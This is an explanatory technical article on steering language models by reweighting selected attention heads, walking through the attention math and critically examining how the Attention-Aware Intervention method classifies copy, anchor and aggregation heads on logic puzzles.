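# Steering language models by reweighting selected attention heads: copy, anchor and aggregation roles

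## What is attention reweighting?

Attention reweighting is a way of steering a language model while it runs. Many small units in the model, called attention heads, set how much each piece of text draws on the pieces before it. Someone with access to the model's internals can change these proportions so that an instruction or a rule counts for more, without altering the model's parameters. Most work on the technique aims to get models to follow instructions. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies it to logic problems instead. Its method, Attention-Aware Intervention (AAI), selects heads by their attention patterns and uses them to strengthen the link between each rule's name and its content.

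### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector at each position as a "residual stream". The parts of each layer read from this stream and add their results back into it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

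The heads in a layer run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and the layer adds up their outputs. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the AAI experiments, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this architecture, explains that a layer has several heads so that each can attend to something different, because a single head would average over everything it attends to.

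### How one head computes attention

An attention head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and values are the information it moves. The token that attends is the query token, and the token it attends to is the key token.

For every such pair the head takes the dot product of the query token's query with the key token's key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Stacking all the queries into a matrix $Q$, the keys into $K$ and the values into $V$, the whole computation is

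$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(S + M), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The entries of $S$ are the attention scores. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps them in a reasonable range: if the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so long vectors would produce very large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores push softmax into a region where training barely makes progress.

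Softmax works on one row at a time, and a row belongs to one query token. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the row's total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}+M_{ik}}}$$

The results are the attention weights. Unlike scores, which can be any number, weights lie between 0 and 1, and the weights in a row sum to one. A few recent models are slight exceptions to the sum rule. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned term to the denominator in each head, so the weights on actual tokens sum to a little less than one. Quite a few papers, including the AAI paper, also call the weights "scores".

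The remaining term, $M$, is the causal mask, which prevents the model from using text that does not exist yet when it predicts the next token. It is 0 where the key token is the query token or an earlier one, and $-\infty$ where the key token comes later. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get no weight.

### Reading an attention map

The grid $A$ is the head's attention map, with query tokens as rows and key tokens as columns. For the three tokens of "Gary is round", with scores invented for illustration, it might look like this:

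| Query token | Gary | is | round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary | 1.00 | – | – |
| is | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| round | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Each row shows where one token gets its information. For example, "round" places two thirds of its attention on "Gary". Each column shows which tokens attend to a given token, and how strongly. The causal mask leaves the upper right triangle empty, and the first row is always a single 1 because the first token can attend only to itself. For real prompts, which have hundreds or thousands of tokens, researchers draw the map as a heat map and look for lines and diagonals.

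### What happens when one score changes

The last row is computed from scores of 2 for "Gary", 1 for "is" and 0 for "round". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to the last score raises its exponential from 1 to 2.72 and the total to 12.83, so the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

The scores of "Gary" and "is" did not change, but both tokens lost weight. The weights in a row must sum to one, so the 0.12 that "round" gained came from the other two, in proportion to the weight each held. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) point out in *Don't Lose Focus* that softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row. Adding 1 to all three scores would therefore have changed nothing, because only the differences between scores affect the weights.

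The main hazard of the technique is that the other tokens lose attention. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) asked a model "How do you define art?" under an instruction to sound sad, and used a method called SpotLight to raise the instruction's share of attention. At a moderate setting, the model answered the question in a sad tone. At a stronger one, it only talked about how sad it was and did not answer the question. The paper that introduced SpotLight, *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), also includes a case where an extreme setting makes the output incoherent.

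### Adding to scores and multiplying weights

Some methods add a number to chosen scores before softmax. Others multiply chosen weights after softmax and then rescale the row so that it sums to one again. These are the same operation. Let a token have score $s_j$ and weight $w_j$, and add $\log m_j$ to its score, with $m_j = 1$ for any token left alone. Then

$$e^{s_j + \log m_j} = m_j\, e^{s_j}$$

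$$\text{new weight} = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{s_k}} = \frac{m_j\, w_j}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

where the last step divides top and bottom by the old total. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, rely on this equivalence to treat the two kinds of method as one.

Adding 1 to a score, as in the example, therefore means multiplying the weight by $e$, about 2.72, and renormalising. Doubling a weight before renormalising means adding 0.69 to the score. PASTA, an early method from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), multiplies the weights of all tokens the user did not highlight by 0.01, which is equivalent to adding 4.6 to the scores of the highlighted tokens. A factor of 0 corresponds to adding $-\infty$, as *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) notes, so the causal mask belongs to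 this family too.

The equivalence holds only if we add the constant before softmax. Adding a positive constant to the weights themselves flattens them. If we add 10 to the weights of "Gary" and "is" and renormalise, they become about 0.51 and 0.49, so the head no longer strongly favours "Gary". Zhang and colleagues chose multiplication to avoid this flattening.

Mathematically equivalent forms of reweighting can run at different speeds. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention gets its speed by never writing out the full attention map. Zeng and colleagues argue that attention steering requires writing out the map, which causes a slowdown of up to 2.4-fold. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes the additive form as compatible with FlashAttention. Both claims can be true, because a number fixed in advance can be added to the scores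 without writing out the map, whereas a method that has to inspect the current weights before choosing its number probably can't avoid writing it out.

### Prefill and generation

A model handles a prompt in two phases, as *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, stores every prompt token's keys and values, and produces the first output token. In generation, also called decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, comparing each new token's query with the stored keys. Prefill computes all the prompt's rows of the attention map together, and each generation step adds one row at the bottom.

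Nguyen and colleagues reweighted attention only during prefill, to simplify implementation. The generated tokens' own attention rows are therefore unchanged, and reweighting affects them indirectly. It changes a head's output at a prompt token, which changes that token's vector. Every later layer computes its keys and values from the changed vector, and generated tokens attend to those keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the same route more directly, editing the stored keys and values once after prefill, and the edit influences everything the model writes afterwards. A prefill-only change in the last layer has no later layer to affect, so it can matter only through the final prompt token, from which the model predicts its first output token.

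Other methods intervene for longer. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), which steers models toward the image or the text when the two conflict, applies its offsets in both phases.

### Which tokens, how strongly, in which heads

Every reweighting method has to settle these three things.

Each attention score belongs to a query token and a key token, so choosing tokens means choosing pairs. Guardieiro and colleagues' method, InstABoost, raises the scores of all instruction tokens for every query token. *COMPASS* (2025), a method for reducing made-up facts, raises the scores of the supplied context, but only for the newest query token. AAI works on pairs that link a rule's identifier, such as Rule14, to the words of rules. The choice between prefill and generation also limits the available pairs, because it determines which query tokens the method can reach.

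The strength of the boost can be a fixed number, as in InstABoost. SpotLight instead sets a target share of attention and intervenes only when the chosen tokens fall below it. In Guardieiro and colleagues' formulation, it adds log(target share / current share) to those tokens' attention scores. The resulting share is slightly below the target because the boost also increases the row's total. In the running example, a target of 0.20 for "round" would multiply its weight of 0.09 by 2.2, leaving it at 0.18 after renormalising.

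InstABoost and SpotLight steer all attention heads, while COMPASS, PASTA and AAI select which heads to steer. COMPASS ranks the heads in the middle and upper layers and keeps the top 16 in each layer. PASTA tests heads one by one beforehand, and AAI selects them by the patterns in their attention maps.

### Steering vectors and switched-off heads

Two other interventions also act on selected heads, and it is easy to confuse them with reweighting.

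One alternative to reweighting is to add a steering vector, a fixed direction meant to push the model toward some behaviour. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in head outputs that separate true answers from false ones, then added a multiple of each direction to its head's output at every generation step. This raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test of common misconceptions. The added vector is the same for every prompt. Reweighting is more limited because a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and new weights only give a different average of the same vectors. Guardieiro and colleagues suspect that this constraint explains why attention methods kept the text fluent in their tests, while strongly applied steering vectors made it repetitive or nonsensical.

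The other intervention switches a head off by multiplying its whole output by zero. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this to a translation model, one head at a time, to find out which heads mattered. Of the 96 heads they tested in one part of the model, only 8 significantly changed translation quality when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, switched off around six to eight heads to reduce confident wrong answers. Reweighting instead keeps the head active and changes how much it draws from each token.

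Zeng and colleagues' method, V-Steer, sits somewhere in between. It scales the value vectors of chosen tokens and leaves the weights alone, so one token's contribution can grow without shrinking anyone else's. Applied to the last row of the example, the operations compare as follows:

| Operation | Gary | is | round | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Reweighting: add 1 to the score of "round" | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
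| Scaling the value vector of "round" by 2.72 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Adding a steering vector to the head's output | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.00, plus a fixed vector |
| Switching the head off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering vectors are harder to distinguish from reweighting when the vector is added to a head's queries instead of its output, because this also changes the head's attention weights. Luo and colleagues found that each attention score shifts by an amount that depends on how well the steering vector aligns with that token's key, so attention moves, as a side effect, toward tokens whose keys match the vector. In the models they studied, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens typically held 80% of a head's attention. Query steering often reduced the attention on those tokens, and stronger steering reduced it further. They attribute much of the damage that query steering does to reasoning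 and retrieval to this shift in attention.

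## What are copy, anchor and aggregation heads?

Copy, anchor and aggregation heads are Nguyen and colleagues' names for attention heads whose attention maps show one of three shapes. They found the shapes in one model, Qwen3-8B, as it worked through a logic problem in a written format that often repeats short facts. This repetition strongly affects how the maps look.

### A logic problem and its solution

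The problem comes from ProofWriter, a dataset of synthetic puzzles in plain English. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, and the model has to decide whether a further statement is true, false or unknown. In the example, the statement is "Gary is red". These are some of the rules, slightly reworded, including two that turn out not to matter:

- Rule6: Gary is rough.
- Rule8: Rough things are blue.
- Rule10: Rough, blue things are nice.
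- Rule11: Quiet, round things are not nice.
- Rule13: Nice things are round.
- Rule14: Round things are red.
- Rule15: Red things are not quiet.

Facts get rule numbers too, as Rule6 shows. Qwen3-8B started from that fact and applied one rule after another until it reached the statement:

| Rule selected | Premise cited | New premise |
|---|---|---|
| Rule6 | – | Gary is rough |
| Rule8 | Gary is rough | Gary is blue |
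| Rule10 | Gary is blue | Gary is nice |
| Rule13 | Gary is nice | Gary is round |
| Rule14 | Gary is round | Gary is red |

The model cited only "Gary is blue" for Rule10, which also requires Gary to be rough. The step is still sound because the model had already established that he is rough.

The solution uses Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought (CoT), a format the same three researchers introduced a year earlier in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025). In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. An ordinary few-shot CoT prompt contains a few solved problems with the reasoning in free prose, and the model imitates them. In a Symbolic-Aided CoT prompt, the solved problems have numbered rules and every reasoning step takes a fixed form.

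Each step consists of three operations. The model selects a rule that fits what it already knows, infers a new premise, and adds the premise to a knowledge base (KB), a running list of everything established so far. The step that produces "Gary is round" looks like this, with the list shortened:

```
=> F(KB("Gary is nice"), Rule13) => "Gary is round"
# KB = {..., Gary is nice, Gary is round}
```

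F stands for inference. After the last inference, the model writes a "Validate" line that compares the question with the KB and gives the answer, here True. The KB is meant to keep the model from repeating itself, since the model should not add a premise that is already on the list.

The model produces the whole solution in one go, without an external theorem prover or a separate call for each step, so it has to keep track of what each number means. For example, Rule13 appears in the solution only as a tag, and its content is many lines earlier. Nguyen and colleagues designed the format on the assumption that models can connect the two. AAI is an attempt to strengthen that connection.

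### How much the prompt helps by itself

Symbolic-Aided CoT improved reasoning considerably before anyone changed the model's attention. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three open models that Nguyen and colleagues compared:

| Model | Prompt | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoT | 44.83 | 74.00 | 58.00 | 56.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Symbolic-Aided CoT | 68.67 | 89.00 | 59.33 | 55.88 |
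| Qwen3-8B | CoT | 57.83 | 95.80 | 72.67 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | Symbolic-Aided CoT | 78.67 | 97.20 | 77.33 | 65.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | CoT | 62.67 | 97.20 | 81.67 | 74.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | Symbolic-Aided CoT | 77.00 | 97.80 | 86.33 | 65.20 |

The gains were largest on ProofWriter, whose puzzles take five reasoning steps. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 44.83% to 68.67%, or 143 more correct answers out of 600. For Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement came from puzzles whose correct answer is "unknown", which the model had often marked true or false under ordinary CoT. An explicit list of what the model has established plausibly helps with these puzzles. Gains were smaller on ProntoQA, which has similar multi-step puzzles, and on LogicalDeduction, which asks for the order of several objects given some clues. The exception was Llama's 15-point gain on ProntoQA.

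On FOLIO, by contrast, the symbolic format lowered scores. The researchers used 204 of its problems, which experts wrote about real-world subjects. Qwen3-14B got 18 fewer right with the symbolic format, and the other two models each got two fewer right, which is too small a difference to mean much. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to outside knowledge. Under ordinary CoT, a model may use the fact that the tennis player Djokovic is a famous athlete even though the problem never mentions it, whereas the symbolic format restricts the model to the listed facts. If that is right, part of the drop comes from the format working as intended.

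It is less clear which part of the format produces the gains, because it adds rule numbers, symbols, a list of known facts and a fixed search order to ordinary CoT all at once. The ablations removed only the KB lines and the Validate line. The researchers concluded that the KB lines help the model avoid loops and that Validate helps it refer back to the question.

The format also does not correct some errors. One puzzle included the rule that quiet people are nice and the fact that Erin is nice. Under both prompts, Qwen3-8B reversed the rule and concluded that Erin is quiet. In the symbolic version, it cited the rule by number but still got the content wrong.

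### Three shapes in one layer

To find out why the format works, Nguyen and colleagues plotted attention maps from the last layer of Qwen3-8B for the Gary problem. Symbols such as "=>" received much less attention than words such as "Gary" and "round". Among the cells with high attention, they identified three patterns.

In Head 28, the bright cells lie on the main diagonal, so each token attends almost entirely to itself. This is clearest for content words, including "Gary", "round", "blue" and "rough". The researchers called this head an anchor head and proposed that it retains information about the premises.

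Head 8 has vertical lines in its attention map. Once the model has written "Gary is round", many of the tokens that follow attend to "round". This is an aggregation head, which reportedly helps the model match a new premise with the rules that apply to it. Here, that rule would be Rule14, which applies to round things.

Head 22 has short diagonals away from the main one, where the model writes "Gary is round" a second time, in the KB. Each word in the second "Gary is round" attends to the same word in the first one. The researchers named it a copy head because they think it copies the premise into the KB.

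The published illustration shows three of the 32 heads in one of the model's 36 layers, on one generated example. It shows that the shapes occur, but not whether a head keeps its shape on other problems. It also covers reasoning that the model generated, whereas AAI changes attention only in prefill. Similar patterns may well appear in the prompt's solved problems, which have the same format, but the illustration does not cover them.

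The roles are interpretations, and choosing heads from the last layer makes the anchor role hard to accept, because no later layer can use the information an anchor head retains. Even in earlier layers, the residual stream already carries each token's vector forward, so a head that attends to its own token is useful only if it does more than retain information. The aggregation role is easier to defend, because a head that attends to "round" just before the model names a rule could directly make "Rule14" more likely.

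### Copy heads and induction heads

The best-known heads that copy text are induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they are a major source of models' ability to learn from their prompts. Suppose a model has read "Gary is round" and later reads "Gary" again. An induction head at the second "Gary" attends to "is", the token that followed the first "Gary", and makes the model more likely to write "is" next. The induction head can search for a token that came after "Gary" because another head, in an earlier layer, gives every token information about the token before it.

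Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they test on repeated sequences of random tokens. It attends to the token that came next last time, and its output makes the model more likely to produce that token. An AAI copy head attends one token earlier. For the second occurrence of "Gary is round", idealised heads would attend as follows:

| Query token | Anchor head | Copy head (AAI) | Aggregation head | Induction head |
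|---|---|---|---|---|
| second "Gary" | itself | first "Gary" | first "round" | first "is" |
| second "is" | itself | first "is" | first "round" | first "round" |
| second "round" | itself | first "round" | first "round" | the token after the first "round" |

Copy heads and induction heads each produce a short diagonal on the map. The two diagonals are only one column apart, so they are easy to confuse by eye, especially in the AAI paper's main figure, which labels its axes in groups of five tokens.

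The difference of one column matters because by the time the second "is" attends to the first, the model has already written "is" and must produce "round" next. An induction head would attend to "round" at this point, but the copy head attends to the "is" before it. This might still help if the vector at the first "is" contains the model's earlier prediction that "round" would follow, but the map doesn't show whether it does.

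Olsson and colleagues' second property, copying, cannot be seen on an attention map, because the map shows only where a head attends and copying in their sense depends on what the head writes into the residual stream. They report that models have quite a few copying heads and that induction heads are only a subset of them. AAI, by contrast, uses "copy" to describe only the shape of the attention map.

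AAI's copy heads more closely resemble duplicate heads, which attend to tokens that appear more than once. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of named heads, gives the example of a sentence that mentions Mary once and John twice, where the correct continuation is "Mary". A duplicate head detects that "John" is repeated, and other heads use this information to make "John" less likely. Attention between repeated words can therefore help a model avoid a word as well as reproduce it.

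In their paper on the prompt format, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Symbolic-Aided CoT strengthens induction heads. That is plausible for such repetitive text, but Head 22, as they describe it, is not an induction head.

### Other meanings of "aggregate" and "anchor"

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) uses "aggregate head" for a different attention pattern. When the models it studies answer multiple-choice questions, a gather head condenses the words of each answer option into the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the final token of the prompt attends to those line breaks, most strongly to the one after the correct option. This pattern is a row on the attention map, with one token drawing on several earlier ones, whereas an AAI aggregation head shows a column, with many tokens drawing on one.

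The two accounts are similar in that "round" is the last word of its premise and the line break is the last token of its option. Later tokens that attend to "round" may therefore be receiving a summary of the whole premise, which an earlier head had gathered there.

Bick and colleagues found their heads by removing them, not by looking at their attention maps. In a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the gather head or the aggregate head lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. The aggregate head was head 24 in layer 17. A head with the same number helps select both premises and rules in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), the AAI researchers' later work on the same model. That study also found the head without relying on its map, and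 it names heads by what happens when their outputs are replaced. So a head that matters for multiple-choice questions seems to matter for logic puzzles too.

"Anchor" is even more likely to mislead. In AAI it means a head in which tokens attend to themselves, but elsewhere it tends to mean a piece of text that other text depends on, which is closer to AAI's aggregation pattern. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) uses the word for the answer labels in a prompt's solved examples. In early layers, information from the examples gathers in these labels, and in later layers the model uses them to make its prediction.

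In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use "anchor" for sentences that have an outsized influence on the rest of a model's reasoning, typically those where the model makes a plan or reconsiders an earlier step. They also found "receiver heads", in which much of the later text attends to a few particular sentences. Their attention maps have vertical lines, like those of AAI's aggregation heads, but the lines mark whole sentences instead of single tokens.

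Bogdan and colleagues caution that attention weights do not measure causation, so they measured influence separately. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just after each sentence and 100 times from just before it, then compared the results. Sentences that attracted more attention from receiver heads tended to have more influence on later sentences, but the average correlation was only 0.22.

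## How is a head assigned to a role?

Nguyen and colleagues found the three roles by eye. That is impractical for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, so AAI uses a formula to measure how much of each head's attention map consists of diagonal, vertical and horizontal lines. It then selects the heads whose scores pass fixed cut-offs. These cut-offs are much looser than the descriptions of the roles, so some heads that neither copy nor anchor anything can pass. Some copy heads probably fail.

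### From a map to three scores

The procedure first binarises the map, which means turning every attention weight into a 1 or a 0. Row $i$ belongs to query token $i$ and column $j$ to key token $j$. A cell is active if its weight exceeds a threshold, 0.04 by default:

$$H_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_{ij} > 0.04 \text{ and } i \ge j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After this step, a weight of 0.05 counts as much as a weight of 0.95.

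A line on the map is a run of adjacent active cells. The procedure therefore checks, for each active cell, whether its neighbour in a given direction is active too. It counts these pairs and divides by the number of active cells:

$$s^{\text{diagonal}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}\,H_{i+1,j+1}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}}$$

$$s^{\text{vertical}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}\,H_{i+1,j}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}}$$

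$$s^{\text{horizontal}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}\,H_{i,j+1}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}}$$

In a diagonal pair, the next query token attends to the next key token. In a vertical pair, the next query token attends to the same key token, and in a horizontal pair, one query token attends to two adjacent key tokens. The vertical and horizontal formulas here follow the paper's description of the patterns. The preprint swaps the two formulas, which matters for the aggregation heads.

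A line of $n$ active cells contains $n-1$ neighbouring pairs, so on its own it scores $(n-1)/n$. Three toy maps, each a fragment of a larger one, show the calculation:

| Toy map | Active cells | Diagonal | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor: five tokens in a row each attend to themselves | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy: the second "Gary is round" attends word by word to the first | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
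| Aggregation: four tokens in a row attend to one earlier "round" | 4 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0 |

### Cut-offs and the heads they select

The main version of AAI reweights every head with a diagonal score above 0.3, a threshold meant to select copy and anchor heads. A comparison variant instead reweights aggregation heads, which must have a vertical score above 0.6 and diagonal and horizontal scores both below 0.3.

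How strict these thresholds are depends on the other active cells in the map, because the denominator includes all of them. Suppose a head's only diagonals are copied spans of three tokens. Each span scores 2/3 by itself, so the head passes 0.3 only if more than 45% of its active cells lie in such spans. If the head has one long main diagonal instead, slightly over 30% of its active cells need to lie on it.

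Nguyen and colleagues report that the main rule typically selects 7–20% of a model's heads and the aggregation rule 30–40%. In a model with as many heads as Qwen3-8B, that would be about 80 to 230 heads for the main rule and 350 to 460 for the aggregation rule. No head can be in both groups, since one rule requires a diagonal score above 0.3 and the other a score below 0.3. Roughly half of all heads are in neither. Both groups are much larger than those in the researchers' later work, where they used causal tests and found that about 3% of heads accounted for most of the model's behaviour at each kind of reasoning decision.

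The researchers also plotted the three scores for every head in Qwen3-8B. A large proportion of heads have high vertical scores. Heads in the lower layers, nearest the input, typically score high in all three directions, which the researchers take as a sign that these layers are starting to combine information through more complex dependencies.

The paper describes anchor heads as having a high diagonal score and low scores in the other two directions, but its main rule sets no upper limit on those two scores, so the lower-layer heads can also pass. Five complete layers would make up 14% of the model's heads, so the lower layers alone could supply much of the selection. The paper does not report how many of the selected heads come from each layer.

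### Diagonals that are neither copy nor anchor

The diagonal score does not depend on where a diagonal lies. An anchor head's main diagonal and a copy head's short diagonals both count toward the same total, so a single cut-off cannot separate the two roles. AAI treats both roles alike, so it does not need to separate them. But the experiments always reweighted both kinds of head together, so the results cannot show which kind was responsible for a gain.

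Some heads with a diagonal in their attention map have neither role. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) includes attention maps for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model in the Qwen family, averaged over a collection of long prompts. In some heads, attention concentrates on the current token, one token back or two tokens back, and in others at a fixed distance of more than 500 tokens. Each of these heads has a diagonal along the length of its map, whatever the text. A head that always attends to the previous token would score almost 1 on AAI's diagonal measure.

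The following table gives scores for three invented heads on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. All three pass the main rule:

| What the head does | Diagonal | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token attends only to the previous one | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Each token puts 5% on itself and spreads the rest equally over earlier tokens | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

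The second head is about as far from an anchor head as possible, but it passes because of the start of the prompt. In row 10 each token gets a weight of 0.1, which is above the threshold, and cells stay active through row 24, where the weights are 0.042. From row 25 on, every weight is 0.04 or less and no cells are active. The 300 active cells therefore form a solid triangle in the first 24 rows. Of these, 276 have an active diagonal neighbour, which gives a score of 0.92, and the other two directions give the same count. A prompt ten times as long would produce the same scores because it would add no active cells.

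The third head isn't an anchor head either, since only 5% of each token's attention stays on the token itself. It still reaches 0.98 because binarising discards the size of the weights.

Most of these problems have simple remedies. The procedure could add up diagonal pairs separately for each distance $i-j$. Distance 0 would identify anchor heads, and a single fixed distance would identify heads that always look the same number of tokens back. Copy heads would have pairs at several distances, since repeated spans are different distances apart. Neuronpedia's *Attention Visualizer*, an online tool for inspecting heads, already scores self-attention, attention to the previous token and induction separately. Upper limits on the vertical and horizontal scores would exclude the head that attends equally to everything.

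### The first token

Many heads in language models place most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. A common explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to has to put its attention somewhere.

An attention sink appears on the map as a vertical line down the first column. If every token in a long prompt attends only to the first one, the vertical score is almost 1 and the other two are 0. The aggregation rule selects this head, although the head doesn't pass on a newly derived premise such as "Gary is round", which is the role Nguyen and colleagues describe. Many of the 30–40% are probably heads of this kind. Leaving out the first column before scoring would be an easy way to check.

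The same column can make a real copy head fail. Imagine a prompt of 13 tokens whose last three repeat an earlier three-token span. A copy head links those three to their earlier occurrences. The first ten tokens have nothing to copy, and all attend to the first token. The map then has 13 active cells:

- The copied span contributes two diagonal pairs, for a diagonal score of 2/13, or 0.15.
- The column of ten cells contributes nine vertical pairs, for a vertical score of 9/13, or 0.69.
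- There are no horizontal pairs.

So AAI would miss this head, and the aggregation variant would select it, even though it copies correctly at every opportunity.

Real Symbolic-Aided CoT prompts make it easier for a head to qualify as a copy head, since they contain far more repetition. In the first solved example of the ProofWriter prompt, "The tiger likes the cow" appears eight times: as a rule, as the fact selected in the solution, as a cited premise, and in five successive versions of the knowledge base. Each version also repeats the whole previous list, which allows diagonals much longer than three cells. A copy head's score therefore depends on the prompt's format as well as on the head, so the same head could pass with this prompt and fail with one that repeats less.

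### Longer prompts

The weights in a row sum to one, so at most 24 cells in a row can be above 0.04. This limit hardly matters early in the prompt, where a token can be active with less than an equal share of attention. An equal share is 0.1 at row 10 but only 0.001 at row 1,000, where a token needs more than 40 times that share to be active.

Softmax makes the difference larger. As Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, point out, attention spreads out as sequences get longer. Suppose one token's attention score is 5 higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal. Its weight among $n$ tokens is

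$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + (n-1)}$$

If the head's score for that token stays the same relative to the other tokens, the weight is 0.60 with 100 tokens, 0.13 with 1,000, and 0.03 with 5,000. At 5,000 tokens, the cell is no longer active.

Prompt length can change a head's classification in at least two ways. As the prompt grows, weak links disappear from later rows, so the scores depend on the start of the prompt and a few very strong links. A column at the first token also gains a cell with almost every new token, while copied diagonals grow only when text repeats. On long prompts with little repetition, a copy head that falls back on the first token would therefore score more like an aggregation head.

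Nguyen and colleagues used 0.04 and 0.3 as defaults throughout their main comparison and report that accuracy is robust to changes in both. This supports the method's results but provides little evidence about whether the selected heads are copy and anchor heads. A threshold inversely proportional to the number of available tokens would remove much of the dependence on length.

### The exchanged formulas

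In the preprint, the formula labelled "vertical" measures horizontal lines. It compares $H_{i,j}$ with $H_{i,j+1}$, while the formula labelled "horizontal" compares $H_{i,j}$ with $H_{i+1,j}$. The paper defines $i$ as the query token and $j$ as the key token, and puts query tokens on the vertical axis of its maps, so moving from $j$ to $j+1$ is a step to the right.

The labels would still be wrong if $i$ were the key token. An active cell must have $i \ge j$, so the active cells would then be those in which tokens attend to later text, which the causal mask forbids. Either the labels are misprinted or the experiments used the wrong scores.

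If the released code matches the printed formulas, the main version of AAI is unaffected because it uses only the diagonal score. The aggregation variant, however, would select heads in which one token attends to a run of adjacent tokens, and it would reject heads with strong columns because their "horizontal" score would exceed 0.3. Head 8, the paper's own example of an aggregation head, would probably be rejected. The "aggregation heads" in any comparison with copy or anchor heads would then be heads that attend to several neighbouring tokens at once.

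The mistake is more likely to be in the printed formulas than in the code. Attention sinks are common and produce columns in the attention map, so correct code should give many heads in Qwen3-8B high vertical scores, as the paper reports. Code that followed the printed formulas would have given those heads high horizontal scores instead. This inference assumes that Qwen3-8B has as many sink heads as similar models do, so the code itself would be better evidence.

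### One selection per model or one per prompt

Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether AAI selects heads afresh for each problem or once for each model. The formulas suggest a fresh selection each time, because they take a single attention map sized to one input, and the paper describes no averaging over prompts. But the paper also reports negligible extra computation, which fits a fixed list better. Scoring each new prompt would require the full map of every head, which fast attention software never writes out.

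Within one dataset the choice may make little difference. The ProofWriter prompt has two solved problems, which take up most of its length, followed by the new one. Because of the causal mask, the new problem cannot affect the solved ones, so the unmodified model produces the same attention rows for them in all 600 puzzles, and only the rows for the new problem vary. Most heads would therefore keep similar scores from one puzzle to the next, though those near a cut-off might move in or out of a role.

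The solved problems also change between datasets. ProofWriter's knowledge base repeats whole sentences, while ProntoQA's longer example mostly lists single words, such as "yumpus" and "aggressive". A head might therefore qualify as a copy head with one prompt but not with the other. Heads that attend at a fixed distance should be more stable, because *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* compared ordinary prompts with randomly generated ones and concluded that such heads are intrinsic to the model. A list of heads chosen on one dataset would therefore transfer more reliably for fixed-distance heads than for the copy heads that AAI is looking for.

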